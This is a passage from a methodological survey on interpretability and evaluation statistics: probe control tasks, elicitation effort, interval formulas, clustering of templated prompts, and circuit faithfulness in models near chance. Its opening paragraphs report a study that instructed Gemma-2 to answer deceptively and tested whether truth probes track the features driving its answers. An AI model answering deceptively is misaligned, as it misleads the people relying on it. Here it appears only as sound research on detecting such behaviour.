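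Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a more detailed test of this kind on Google's Gemma-2 9B. They told the model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features, to find which features a truth probe relied on and which features the model's answer was most sensitive to. The two lists shared only about 12% of their top features.

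When they then removed the features on both lists, 13% to 27% of the model's answers changed, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. Most of what this probe read therefore had little influence on the answer, although it had more than random features did.

Ding and Zhang's evidence on whether a model uses the information it encodes is mixed. In one Qwen model, they removed the direction in the activations that separated "yes" from "no" on questions that agree with common sense. This erased 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for paired prompts with opposite answers, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But pushing the activations along that direction changed accuracy on the counterintuitive questions by at most 2.5 percentage points.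 Replacing all the activations at one layer and position with those from a matched common-sense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. This doesn't show that the model could use information it already had, because the replacement may have supplied the right answer. Circuit analysis would give more direct evidence if it found part of the mechanism for the behaviour still working in the failing model.

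### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself. Suppose the probe's task is to label words by part of speech, using 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be tag 17 and "cat" always tag 3. Nothing in the language could have taught the model these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

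selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved its score largely by memorising words. Selectivity can also change the conclusion about where a model represents something. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

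The random labels have to match the shortcut the researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into another run will make the model succeed. Copying states from early in the chain succeeds more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. For the two main models, the probes' average AUC was 0.28 and 0.26 higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they used information beyond position.

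Barez and colleagues say that low selectivity leaves open whether a probe relied on spurious features or on relevant structure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads information from a model through prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which suggests that it learns the task by itself, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that good performance on random labels must come entirely from the probe. High selectivity does not show whether the model uses the information.

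### Fixing the effort in advance

Prompting and training can also create new abilities. In Ferrara's study of altered activations, a copy of one model reported alterations perfectly after training. Training may have given the copy a new ability or connected its answers to information already in its activations, and the perfect score is compatible with both.

The case for a hidden ability is stronger when the intervention used to reveal it can add less. Subtracting the same number from every margin can't improve the ranking of the items, so the ranking must have been there already. Worked examples could teach a model something, which is why Villuri and colleagues compared the AUC before and after adding them. They also let Qwen3-0.6B write out its reasoning before answering, and accuracy rose to 90.2%, well above the 81% that a better threshold could achieve. The written reasoning therefore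 probably added computation that the immediate answer lacked. Training on thousands of examples could add far more.

If researchers set no limit on effort, they can never conclude that an ability is absent, because someone can always suggest another prompt or more training. They can avoid this by deciding in advance which prompt formats and scoring rules they will try, how many worked examples they will include, and how much training they will allow. A finding of absence then applies only to that amount of effort. Villuri and colleagues' correction is a good example because it has one adjustable number, a fixed procedure for choosing it, and a test on logical structures that were not used to choose it. Ding and Zhang similarly fixed their probe and its layer before applying it to the counterintuitive questions.

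Researchers who try many prompts need to test the best one on separate items. Suppose they test 20 formats on 50 two-way items each, and the model guesses every time. If the results are independent, the best format will score about 63% on average, but only about 50% on fresh items.

Researchers can also adapt control tasks to training. Alongside the real task, they could train the model for the same number of steps on an arbitrary rule of similar complexity that it couldn't have learned before. If 500 examples raise accuracy on new items to 95% for the real task and 94% for the arbitrary rule, the training was enough to teach either from scratch. If accuracy on the arbitrary rule reaches only 55%, the model probably already had much of what the real task requires.

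## How much a small set of prompts can rule out

Even when researchers have fixed the prompt format and the scoring rule in advance, a test score only estimates how often the model is right on all prompts of a certain kind, because they can test only some of them. A model that is right 60% of the time on a two-way task will get 10 or fewer right out of 20 about a quarter of the time, which looks like guessing. The number of prompts determines which true accuracies researchers can rule out after seeing such a score.

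### When the model gets nothing right

If a model's true accuracy is p and its results on different prompts are independent, it gets all n prompts wrong with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest accuracy still compatible with a score of zero is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 3/n is a good approximation unless n is very small. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

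| Prompts, all wrong | Highest compatible accuracy | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 70 | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A model that fails on all of 20 prompts could still be right on one prompt in eight. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same bound to safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful answers, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

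Kaur also points out that zero successes are weaker evidence of absence when the behaviour being tested for is rarer. Suppose a model either can never do a task or does it 10% of the time. A model with 10% accuracy has a 12% chance of failing 20 prompts in a row, so zero successes are about eight times more likely from a model that can never do the task. If the alternative is 1% accuracy, the chance of 20 failures rises to 82%, and the result barely distinguishes the two possibilities.

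This bound is useful for greedy scores, because a model without the behaviour may well score zero. It is less useful for two-way forced choice, where guessing gives 50%.

### Scores at chance

For scores other than zero, a good choice is the Wilson interval. It contains every true accuracy from which the observed score is at most z standard errors away. With s as the observed share of right answers and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

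centre = (s + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z/(1 + z²/n) × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))

For a two-way score of exactly 50%, the centre is 50% and only the width depends on the number of prompts:

| Prompts | 95% interval for a score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 30% to 70% |
| 70 | 39% to 61% |
| 200 | 43% to 57% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% |

With 20 prompts, the most likely score for a model that is guessing is also compatible with an accuracy of 70%, the threshold Variengien and Winsor used to select models for study. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many prompts.

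The interval can also be wide when the score is near chance. A model that gets 15 of 50 four-way questions right scores 30%, where chance is 25%, and the Wilson interval runs from 19% to 44%. If the model either knows an answer or guesses, 44% accuracy means it knows about a quarter of the answers. The data are compatible with that and with a model that knows none, so the verdict should be undetermined.

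### Where the standard formula fails

Many studies that report an interval use a simpler formula, s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that the average of enough independent results has a nearly normal distribution. With few prompts, this approximation can be poor. At a score of 0% or 100%, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that a model that failed on all eight prompts tested is certain to fail on every other prompt.

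Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of results for each test length of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the data, also fell short. Wilson intervals performed well, as did Bayesian intervals based on the initial assumption that every accuracy is equally likely.

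Bowyer and colleagues warn in their title against using the standard formula with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints", but they decline to name an exact number above which it becomes safe. That number depends on the true accuracy, which the researcher doesn't know.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) introduced a software package called evalstats and compared 11 types of interval for right-or-wrong data, using true accuracies from 2% to 98%. The table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true accuracy.

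| | 15 prompts | 100 prompts | Worst case in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 69.1% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Wilson interval | 95.6% | 94.6% | 90.8% |

The standard formula does worst when the true accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 2% gets none of 15 prompts right 74% of the time, and each time the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%. The formula did better when Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, at 84.9% with 15 prompts. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 prompts, and the package reports no statistics below 15.

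On a two-way task with a score near 50%, the choice of interval formula hardly matters. For 10 right answers out of 20, the standard interval is 28% to 72% and the Wilson interval is 30% to 70%. The standard interval fails for greedy scores close to zero, which most often lead researchers to call a behaviour absent.

### How many prompts a test needs

Researchers can calculate in advance how many prompts they need to detect a given accuracy. For a two-way task with a true accuracy of p, a test at the 5% level has 80% power when

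n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The normal approximation is rough for the smallest numbers in this table:

| True accuracy | Prompts needed to detect a difference from 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 80% | 20 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

A set of 50 prompts is therefore large enough to detect an accuracy of 70% but will usually miss one of 60%.

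Showing that a behaviour is absent takes a different calculation, because the whole 90% interval has to fit inside the equivalence margin. If the true accuracy is exactly 50% and the margin is ±10 percentage points, 80% power requires

n = ((1.645 + 1.28) × 0.5 / 0.1)² ≈ 214

The second number is 1.28 here instead of 0.84 because the score can be too high or too low. The researcher accepts a 20% risk of an inconclusive result, split into 10% on each side.

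Singh's planning formula for compressed models uses 0.84. For this example, it gives 155 prompts, but a model that guesses would then pass the equivalence test only about 60% of the time. Singh's tables are meant to give 80% power when the true difference is zero, so their item counts should be about 39% higher. A typical comparison with a margin of ±2 points would need about 2,570 items instead of 1,855.

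These numbers also apply only to the most favourable case, where the model is guessing. If its true accuracy is 55%, which is still inside the ±10-point margin, the test needs about 610 prompts. With a margin of ±5 points, the test needs about 856 prompts even if the model is guessing.

An equivalence test with too few prompts cannot succeed, whatever the model does. With 50 prompts and a score of exactly 50%, the 90% interval extends 11.6 points to each side, so the test can't establish absence within a margin of ±10 points. It needs at least 68 prompts to do so. With 70, the test succeeds only if the model gets exactly 35 right, which a guessing model does about one time in ten. Researchers can calculate these limits before running a study.

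### Scores close to a cut-off

Small sets also cause errors when researchers sort models by an accuracy threshold. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 75% and the threshold is 70%. With 20 prompts, the model needs at least 14 right answers, and it falls short 21% of the time. If the rule requires a score above 70%, it needs 15 and falls short 38% of the time. With 200 prompts and a rule of at least 70%, it falls short about 5% of the time.

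A model that belongs below the mark can just as easily pass. A model with a true accuracy of 65% gets 14 or more right out of 20 about 42% of the time, and a model that guesses does so about 6% of the time. A study that tests many models on 20 prompts each will therefore misclassify some of them in both directions.

Researchers add a further problem if they choose the mark after looking at the scores. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer research, explains that splitting patients at a percentile chosen in advance does not bias the results, and contrasts this with searching for the split that gives the smallest p-value. A researcher who tries marks of 60%, 65% and 70% and keeps the one that best separates large models from small ones would be doing the same kind of search.

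### Prompts from the same template

The calculations so far treat the prompts as independent. But researchers often write a few sentence patterns and fill each one with many names and places. If the model is wrong on one version of a pattern, it will tend to be wrong on the others too.

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if success on one prompt from a template doesn't help to predict success on another, and 1 if all the prompts from a template succeed or fail together. With m prompts per template, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

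design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of prompts = n / design effect

If 200 prompts come from 10 templates, 20 from each, and the within-template correlation ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 200 prompts are then equivalent to about 30 independent ones. For a two-way score of 50%, the interval widens from 43–57% to about 33–67%.

Adding more names barely helps, because as m grows the effective number of prompts approaches the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 33 in this example. Spreading the same 200 prompts over 20 templates would raise the effective number to 54. At the same ρ, the 100,000 prompts that Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates would have an effective number of at most 50. This makes little difference to their main finding, because GPT-2 small's score is far from chance even with 50 prompts.

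The value of 0.3 is an illustration, and real values vary widely. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, reused 350 prompts across models and conditions. It found a correlation of 0.171 between responses to the same prompt, so its 8,830 responses held about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. Its published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow, but correcting them did not change the direction of any main effect.

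The problem was much worse in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance. Its questions were generated from a set of rules, about 45 per rule, and the correlation within a rule was between 0.87 and 0.91. Several thousand questions therefore gave only about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation widened the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the benchmark could no longer separate its three leading models.

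Comparisons of circuits also suggest that prompts from the same template should be treated as a group. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 prompts for a single task, identified the circuit of most important connections for each prompt separately, and compared the circuits. When GPT-2 small matched verbs to subjects, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within each group and hardly any between the groups. Circuits also depended on the template when the task was choosing the right name or completing a range of years. The study measured the overlap of circuits, not of right answers, so it doesn't give a value for ρ. But if a model handles two templates with different components, it could easily succeed on one and fail on the other.

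Clustering is especially important when the score is zero. If the prompts were independent, zero right answers out of 200 would put an upper limit of 1.5% on the true accuracy. If all the prompts from a template succeed or fail together, the 200 prompts amount to 10 trials, and the limit is 26%. For a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of prompts is 30, and using that number in the formula gives a limit of about 9.5%. Kaur considers this shortcut only a rough guide, because the exact formula applies to a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation.

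Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups, as when several questions concern one passage of text, and compared methods of computing intervals. The usual correction for clustering still gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. Only a Bayesian model that allowed each group its own accuracy performed well at every sample size.

Researchers may not know which prompts belong together, for instance when they collect them from several sources. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning. It finds that treating all prompts as independent consistently overstates the effective number of prompts.

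Researchers need these corrections only when their claim extends beyond the sentence patterns they tested. If they test 10 patterns and conclude that the model cannot identify the receiver of a gift, those patterns are a sample of all the ways to describe a gift, and the interval needs correcting. The ordinary interval is adequate if they conclude only that the model fails on those 10 patterns, because differences between the patterns are then part of the result.

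### Many models and checkpoints

The more models a study tests, the more likely it is to produce at least one false absence. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 60%, and a researcher tests each on 194 prompts, which gives 80% power. On average, two of the ten will show no significant difference from chance. If the test results are independent, there is an 89% probability that at least one will.

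The usual corrections for multiple tests make this problem worse if a researcher treats every non-significant result as an absence. They reduce false claims of presence by requiring stronger evidence for each model, so more of the models that have the behaviour will fall short and be wrongly declared to lack it.

Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for comparing several models on small samples. The correction widens each model's interval, which is safer because it shows the loss of precision. For 95% confidence that all k intervals contain their true values, it sets the confidence level of each to 0.95^(1/k), which is about 99.5% for ten models. A score of 50% on 70 prompts then has an interval of 34% to 66% instead of 39% to 61%.

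Comparing models on the same prompts can recover some of the lost precision, because both models face the same easy and hard items. Suppose one checkpoint gets 35 of 70 prompts right and a later one gets 42, a gain of 10 percentage points. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.016 if the later checkpoint corrected seven errors and made no new ones, but about 0.3 if it corrected 21 errors and made 14 new ones. Singh estimates that pairing reduces the number of items an equivalence test needs by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark.

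Checkpoints also differ for reasons unrelated to the choice of prompts. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) followed models with one billion parameters through the end of training. Accuracy on a set of science questions spanned 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints. The confidence interval for a single checkpoint does not account for this variation, so a model near a cut-off might pass at one checkpoint and fail at the next.

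Heineman and colleagues found that averaging over checkpoints made predictions from small models more reliable. Averaging doesn't make up for a small prompt set, however, because if all the checkpoints answer the same 70 prompts and those prompts happen to be hard, the average will be too low as well.

### What logit differences add

A test based on logit differences needs fewer prompts than one that counts right answers. Suppose again that logit differences have a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. A test of the mean then has 80% power when

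n = (2.8 × s/μ)²

A two-way accuracy of 60% corresponds to a μ/s of 0.253, so the test needs about 122 prompts instead of the 194 it would need if it only counted right answers. At 55% accuracy, it needs about 497 instead of 783. Both are reductions of about 37%.

Statisticians have long known about this loss in other fields. *Checking assumptions*, an article on the analysis of sex and gender in health research, notes that splitting a normally distributed variable at its median can reduce power as much as discarding 36% of the data. REMARK states that analysts lose the most information when they split a continuous measurement into only two categories.

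Equivalence tests also need fewer prompts when they use logits instead of accuracy. With a spread of 2 logits and a margin of ±0.3 logits, a test needs about 381 prompts for 80% power if the model has no preference. The same margin in accuracy is about 6 percentage points on either side of 50%, and a test based on right answers would need about 600 prompts.

Heineman and colleagues found that a continuous measure often separates models more reliably than accuracy does on language model benchmarks. They recommend choosing the measure with the highest signal-to-noise ratio, where signal is the spread of scores across models and noise is the variation in scores between late checkpoints of one model.

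The size of the gain depends on the logit differences being normally distributed. A few extreme values increase the standard error of the mean but count the same as any others when the researcher counts signs, so counting can then be more efficient. Researchers who use logit differences also still need more templates, since prompts that share a template can share a bias in their logits too.

### The case for small sets

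Researchers who use small sets can fairly reply to much of this that large effects need few prompts. On the name task, GPT-2 small's mean logit difference of 3.56 would be more than 11 standard errors above zero with only 20 independent prompts. Even eight prompts would usually be enough, because at 99.3% accuracy the model would get all eight right about 95% of the time, while a model that guesses would do so once in 256 attempts. The bound for zero successes also applies to zero failures, so eight right answers out of eight exclude any true accuracy below 69% at 95% confidence.

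Tigges and colleagues said they used 70 prompts for the name task because larger datasets "did not provide significantly better results" and 70 examples fitted into GPU memory more easily. They also used 70 for the pronoun task, and 200 each for completing a range of years and matching verbs to subjects. They repeated the measurements over many checkpoints and model sizes, so a larger set would have multiplied the computation needed.

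The experience of Tigges and colleagues supports findings of presence better than findings of absence. A score of 68 out of 70 shows that the set of prompts was large enough, because guessing would almost never produce it, but a score of 35 doesn't show whether the set could have revealed a weaker behaviour. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn, so more prompts would have added little at the end of training, but they could have mattered more early on, when the mean logit difference is small. With 70 prompts and a standard deviation of 2 logits, the 95% interval extends about 0.47 logits on each side of the mean, so a mean preference of 0.3 logits would be indistinguishable from zero.

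The remark about larger datasets is itself a claim of no difference, made without a stated margin.

A small set of prompts can still rule out a strong behaviour. A score of 35 out of 70 rules out an accuracy of 90% beyond reasonable doubt, but not an accuracy of 60%. This result is enough for a researcher who only needs to know that a control set lacks a preference as strong as GPT-2 small's.

The defence also applies to the score more than to the circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) resampled the prompts for several tasks and searched for the circuit again each time. On average, two circuits shared about 56% of the connections that appeared in either. A prompt set large enough to establish a behaviour may therefore be too small to identify the components that produce it.

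## What the internals of a failing model can show

A model that scores near chance may lack the behaviour or have it only weakly, and finding out which can take many more prompts. Researchers could instead look inside the model for parts of the mechanism, since a mechanism can exist without deciding the output. Suppose one attention head raises the logit of the right name by 0.5 on every prompt, while other parts of the model add swings of several logits unrelated to the task. The output will then look much like guessing, even though the head is working. However, many tools for finding such components rank them by their effect on the model's score, and when the score is near chance, there is little effect to measure.

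### Planning features in models that fail

The best evidence that internals can help comes from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which tested whether models choose a word before they reach it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" naturally continues with "an accountant". The model has to produce "an" first, and "an" is right only because "accountant" follows.

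Hanna and Ameisen count this as planning only if the model has an internal representation of the later word that causes it both to produce that word more than one token later, which they call forward planning, and to produce earlier words that fit it, which they call backward planning. For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" and go on to write "is Austin", but this is only forward planning because "is" would fit any capital. Predicting the later word with a probe is not enough to show either kind of planning, because a probe could also predict the future output of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

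They tested five Qwen-3 models on 458 descriptions, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". All five models chose "a" for more than 80% of the descriptions that need it. On the "an" descriptions, they differed greatly:

| Parameters | Share of "an" descriptions answered "an" | Planning features active on these descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | none | very few |
| 4 and 8 billion | middling | many when the model is right, notably fewer when it is wrong |
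| 14 billion | over 80% | many in both cases |

A model that always chose "a" would be right on 77% of the descriptions and would pass a 70% accuracy threshold without showing the behaviour. Hanna and Ameisen avoided this problem by reporting results for "a" and "an" separately.

In a second task, the prompt describes some animals leaving, and the model has to continue with "is" if one remains and "are" otherwise. The smallest models had the vocabulary and could work out the number, but they were missing the link from the number to the verb, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

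Hanna and Ameisen looked for that link using transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates one of the model's MLP blocks, the layers that process each position in the text separately. It expresses the block's computation as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and was tied to the planned word, meaning that it either raised that word's logit directly or had the word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly.

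Where a model had chosen the right article, they then set its planning features to zero, which made "an" less likely. Where it had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely. The gains were slightly larger in the larger models. Neither change had much effect on descriptions that call for "a". As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen active features. Setting those to zero occasionally did harm, but multiplying them did not help.

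Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the 4 and 8 billion parameter models have "nascent planning mechanisms". They are less consistent about the smallest models. In the main text they write that "even poorly-performing models have planning features", but in an appendix they report that the two smallest models seldom have any active. The first statement suggests that the behaviour is weak in these models, and the second that it is absent.

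The outputs of the middle-sized models were enough on their own to show a weak behaviour, because these models sometimes chose "an" when it was correct and seldom chose it when it was wrong. The models did not activate the features strongly enough, which partly explains their failures.

The conclusion about the smallest models depends much more on their internals, and the internal evidence is weaker. These models never chose "an", so there were no correct "an" answers on which to test switching the features off. Multiplying a feature by five shows that a stronger signal would change the answer, but not that the signal has any effect at its normal strength. A more direct test would set the features to zero on the failed examples and check whether the probability of "an" falls.

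The output may also hold more information than the choice of article reveals. The 0.6 billion parameter model answered YES to every logic question because of a badly placed threshold, and it could be choosing "a" every time for the same reason. The AUC of z(an) − z(a) would show whether the model ranks the "an" descriptions higher than the "a" descriptions, and computing it doesn't require analysing any components.

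### Why faithfulness breaks down near chance

Most circuit studies search for the components that best reproduce the model's score, rather than starting from features with a known meaning. They judge the result by faithfulness, a ratio whose denominator is the full model's score minus the score with every component disabled. When the model performs near chance, this denominator is close to zero, so the ratio becomes erratic.

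Suppose a researcher adds one head to a circuit and the circuit's mean logit difference rises by 0.1. Faithfulness rises by about 3 percentage points if its denominator is 3, but by 100 points if its denominator is 0.1, which is enough to take a circuit from explaining none of the behaviour to explaining all of it.

The denominator also has a sampling error of its own. If it varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 logits, 70 prompts give a standard error of about 0.24. A measured denominator of 0.1 is then compatible with true values from −0.37 to 0.57. As long as this range includes zero, a 95% confidence interval for faithfulness has no finite limits, because the true ratio could be arbitrarily large. The last column of the table gives the number of prompts needed to exclude zero:

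| Denominator, in logits | Effect of 0.1 logits on faithfulness | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 points | fewer than 10 |
| 1 | 10 points | 16 |
| 0.3 | 33 points | 171 |
| 0.1 | 100 points | 1,537 |

Even these numbers only make the interval finite. Measuring the denominator to within 10% takes about 100 times as many prompts.

A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on how the other components are disabled. For the 26-head circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose names, Zhang measured a faithfulness of 0.96 when replacing the disabled heads' activations with averages, and 0.64 when replacing them with activations from another prompt. The choice of replacement also affects the score of the fully disabled model. In a model near chance, a shift of 0.1 logits in that score could make the denominator of the faithfulness ratio negative.

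A researcher could drop the ratio and report the gap in logits between the circuit and the full model. This gap remains stable when the model performs near chance, but it no longer distinguishes good circuits from bad ones, because the fully disabled model is also close to the full one.

Tigges and colleagues therefore had good reason to discount circuits from early checkpoints with poor performance. The planning study avoids this problem because its researchers identified features by the word they represent, without using faithfulness, and then tested their effect.

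### Consistent circuits in a model that cannot do the task

Some researchers judge a circuit by whether the model depends on it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define necessity as the extra accuracy a model loses when they disable its circuit instead of a random set of components of the same size and type. They divide this extra loss by the model's original accuracy. They tried to track necessity through the training of OLMo-2-1B, but found it hard to interpret because the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training.

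Dividing by the original accuracy again explains part of the problem. With the 200 test prompts, one changed answer moves necessity by 0.005 if the original accuracy is 100%, and by 0.25 if it is 2%.

They also measured how often the same components recur across prompts. Each prompt's circuit was its top-scoring 10% of components, and each task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits. Reuse is the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. In OLMo, reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined. A search can therefore return very consistent circuits when the model has learned little.

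One explanation is that the search keeps finding components the model uses for everything. Li and Subramani tested this on five trained models and six tasks, including addition, science questions and choosing the right name. With their main search method, disabling another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own, and the average difference was 0.7 percentage points. When they built circuits from individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. But those neurons changed from prompt to prompt, with a median reuse of 4%, compared with 89% for whole components.

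A circuit with low necessity doesn't show that a behaviour is absent either. All five models chose the right name every time, yet disabling the neuron circuits for this task didn't change their accuracy. The mechanism is probably mostly in attention heads, as it is in GPT-2 small, and a circuit made only of MLP neurons leaves them out.

### How circuits vary under resampling

Resampling shows how much a circuit depends on the particular prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* generated 100 datasets for each task by drawing prompts from the original set with replacement, and repeated the whole circuit search on each. The tasks were choosing names, matching verbs to subjects and completing year ranges, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The overlap between circuits averaged about 56% but varied widely, with a standard deviation of about a third of the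 mean. On average, the circuits disagreed with the full model's answer 44% of the time.

Fresh datasets and paraphrased prompts gave more stable circuits, with overlaps of 79% and 80%. This is surprising, because resampling is supposed to imitate drawing fresh data, and it suggests that the 56% may overstate the instability.

Part of the variation comes from the model: in GPT-2 small, the effect of cutting a single connection differed between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. The rest comes from the search, because most searches estimate these effects from gradients to avoid slow exact measurements. With one common estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If a behaviour became ten times weaker and the variation stayed the same, a researcher would need 100 times as many prompts to measure a connection's average effect with the same relative precision.

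Choices of method can matter even more than the prompts. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit for year ranges that shared only 9% of its connections with the most typical circuit. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 80%.

An overlap figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. Low overlap in a failing model is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent, because circuits vary even for a strong behaviour such as the name task in GPT-2 small. High overlap is also weak evidence that the behaviour is present, because circuits for different tasks can overlap too. Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 56% between them, though they counted components instead of connections. A researcher who finds 60% overlap in a failing model should therefore compare that figure with the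 one the same search gives for an unrelated task.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use resampling to reach one of three verdicts on each component. They repeat the circuit search many times, deleting prompts at random each time, and count how often each component enters the circuit. They certify a component as in the circuit if it enters in more than a chosen share τ of the runs, and as out if it stays out in more than that share. Otherwise the method abstains, which resembles a verdict of "undetermined".

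With high confidence, a certified verdict will survive any r additions, removals or replacements of prompts, where p is the probability of deleting each prompt:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

When τ is 0.95 and p is 0.9, r is 5. Each run then uses only about a tenth of the data, or seven of the 70 prompts.

This guarantee concerns the search, so it could mislead a researcher studying a failing model. Suppose the search keeps 1% of the components and picks them at random because the model is guessing. Each component is then left out in 99% of the runs, and the method certifies all of them as out. A search too noisy to find a weak mechanism would produce the same result, so the result is not strong evidence that no mechanism exists.

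### Whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes

A failing model makes many mistakes, so a circuit for it should account for them. Zhang compared circuits with the full model, separating the prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. When average activations replaced the disabled parts, four circuits from different methods matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its mistakes.

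The 26-head circuit matched 99.5% of the model's right answers and 15.2% of its mistakes. Since there are only two candidate answers, the circuit gave the right one whenever it failed to reproduce a mistake. It therefore did the task better than the model it was supposed to explain. This is easy to miss in GPT-2 small, where mistakes are so rare that the circuit still agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts.

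The same pattern would be very misleading in a model at chance, where a researcher might take it as evidence of a hidden ability. If a circuit matched 99.5% of the right answers and 15.2% of the mistakes of a model with 50% accuracy, the circuit's own accuracy would be 92%. It would score this well only because the researcher had disabled the parts of the model that produce the mistakes. The circuit may be a real mechanism that other components override, or the search may have selected components that happened to favour the right answers. Testing the circuit on fresh prompts would help to tell these apart.

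Some mistakes have identifiable causes. Zhang restored attention-head outputs at 63 combinations of head and sentence position. The test used 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. Restoring these outputs raised the share of mistakes reproduced from 14% to 75%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reproduced a median of 29% of the mistakes, and a constant bias towards the wrong name reproduced 20%.

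The object in the sentence often contributed to the mistake. When Zhang replaced the information that the added heads read from a word such as "bone" with information from "snack", the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly explained mistakes. Similar influences could hide a weak behaviour in another model.

Results from models that make more mistakes are less clear. Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the harder science questions that Zhang used to find its circuit. The circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and 54.4% of the mistakes on test questions. The Llama-3.1 8B circuit, with 2% of the connections, reproduced 80.0% and 54.9%. But it reproduced only 46.7% of the right answers whose margins were as narrow as those of the mistakes.

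In that case the circuit reproduced close decisions poorly, whether or not they were mistakes. If nearly all of a failing model's decisions are close, a circuit that contains the relevant mechanism may still reproduce neither the model's right answers nor its mistakes. In the name task, by contrast, the gap remained after Zhang matched the margins.

### Checks for a claim about the internals

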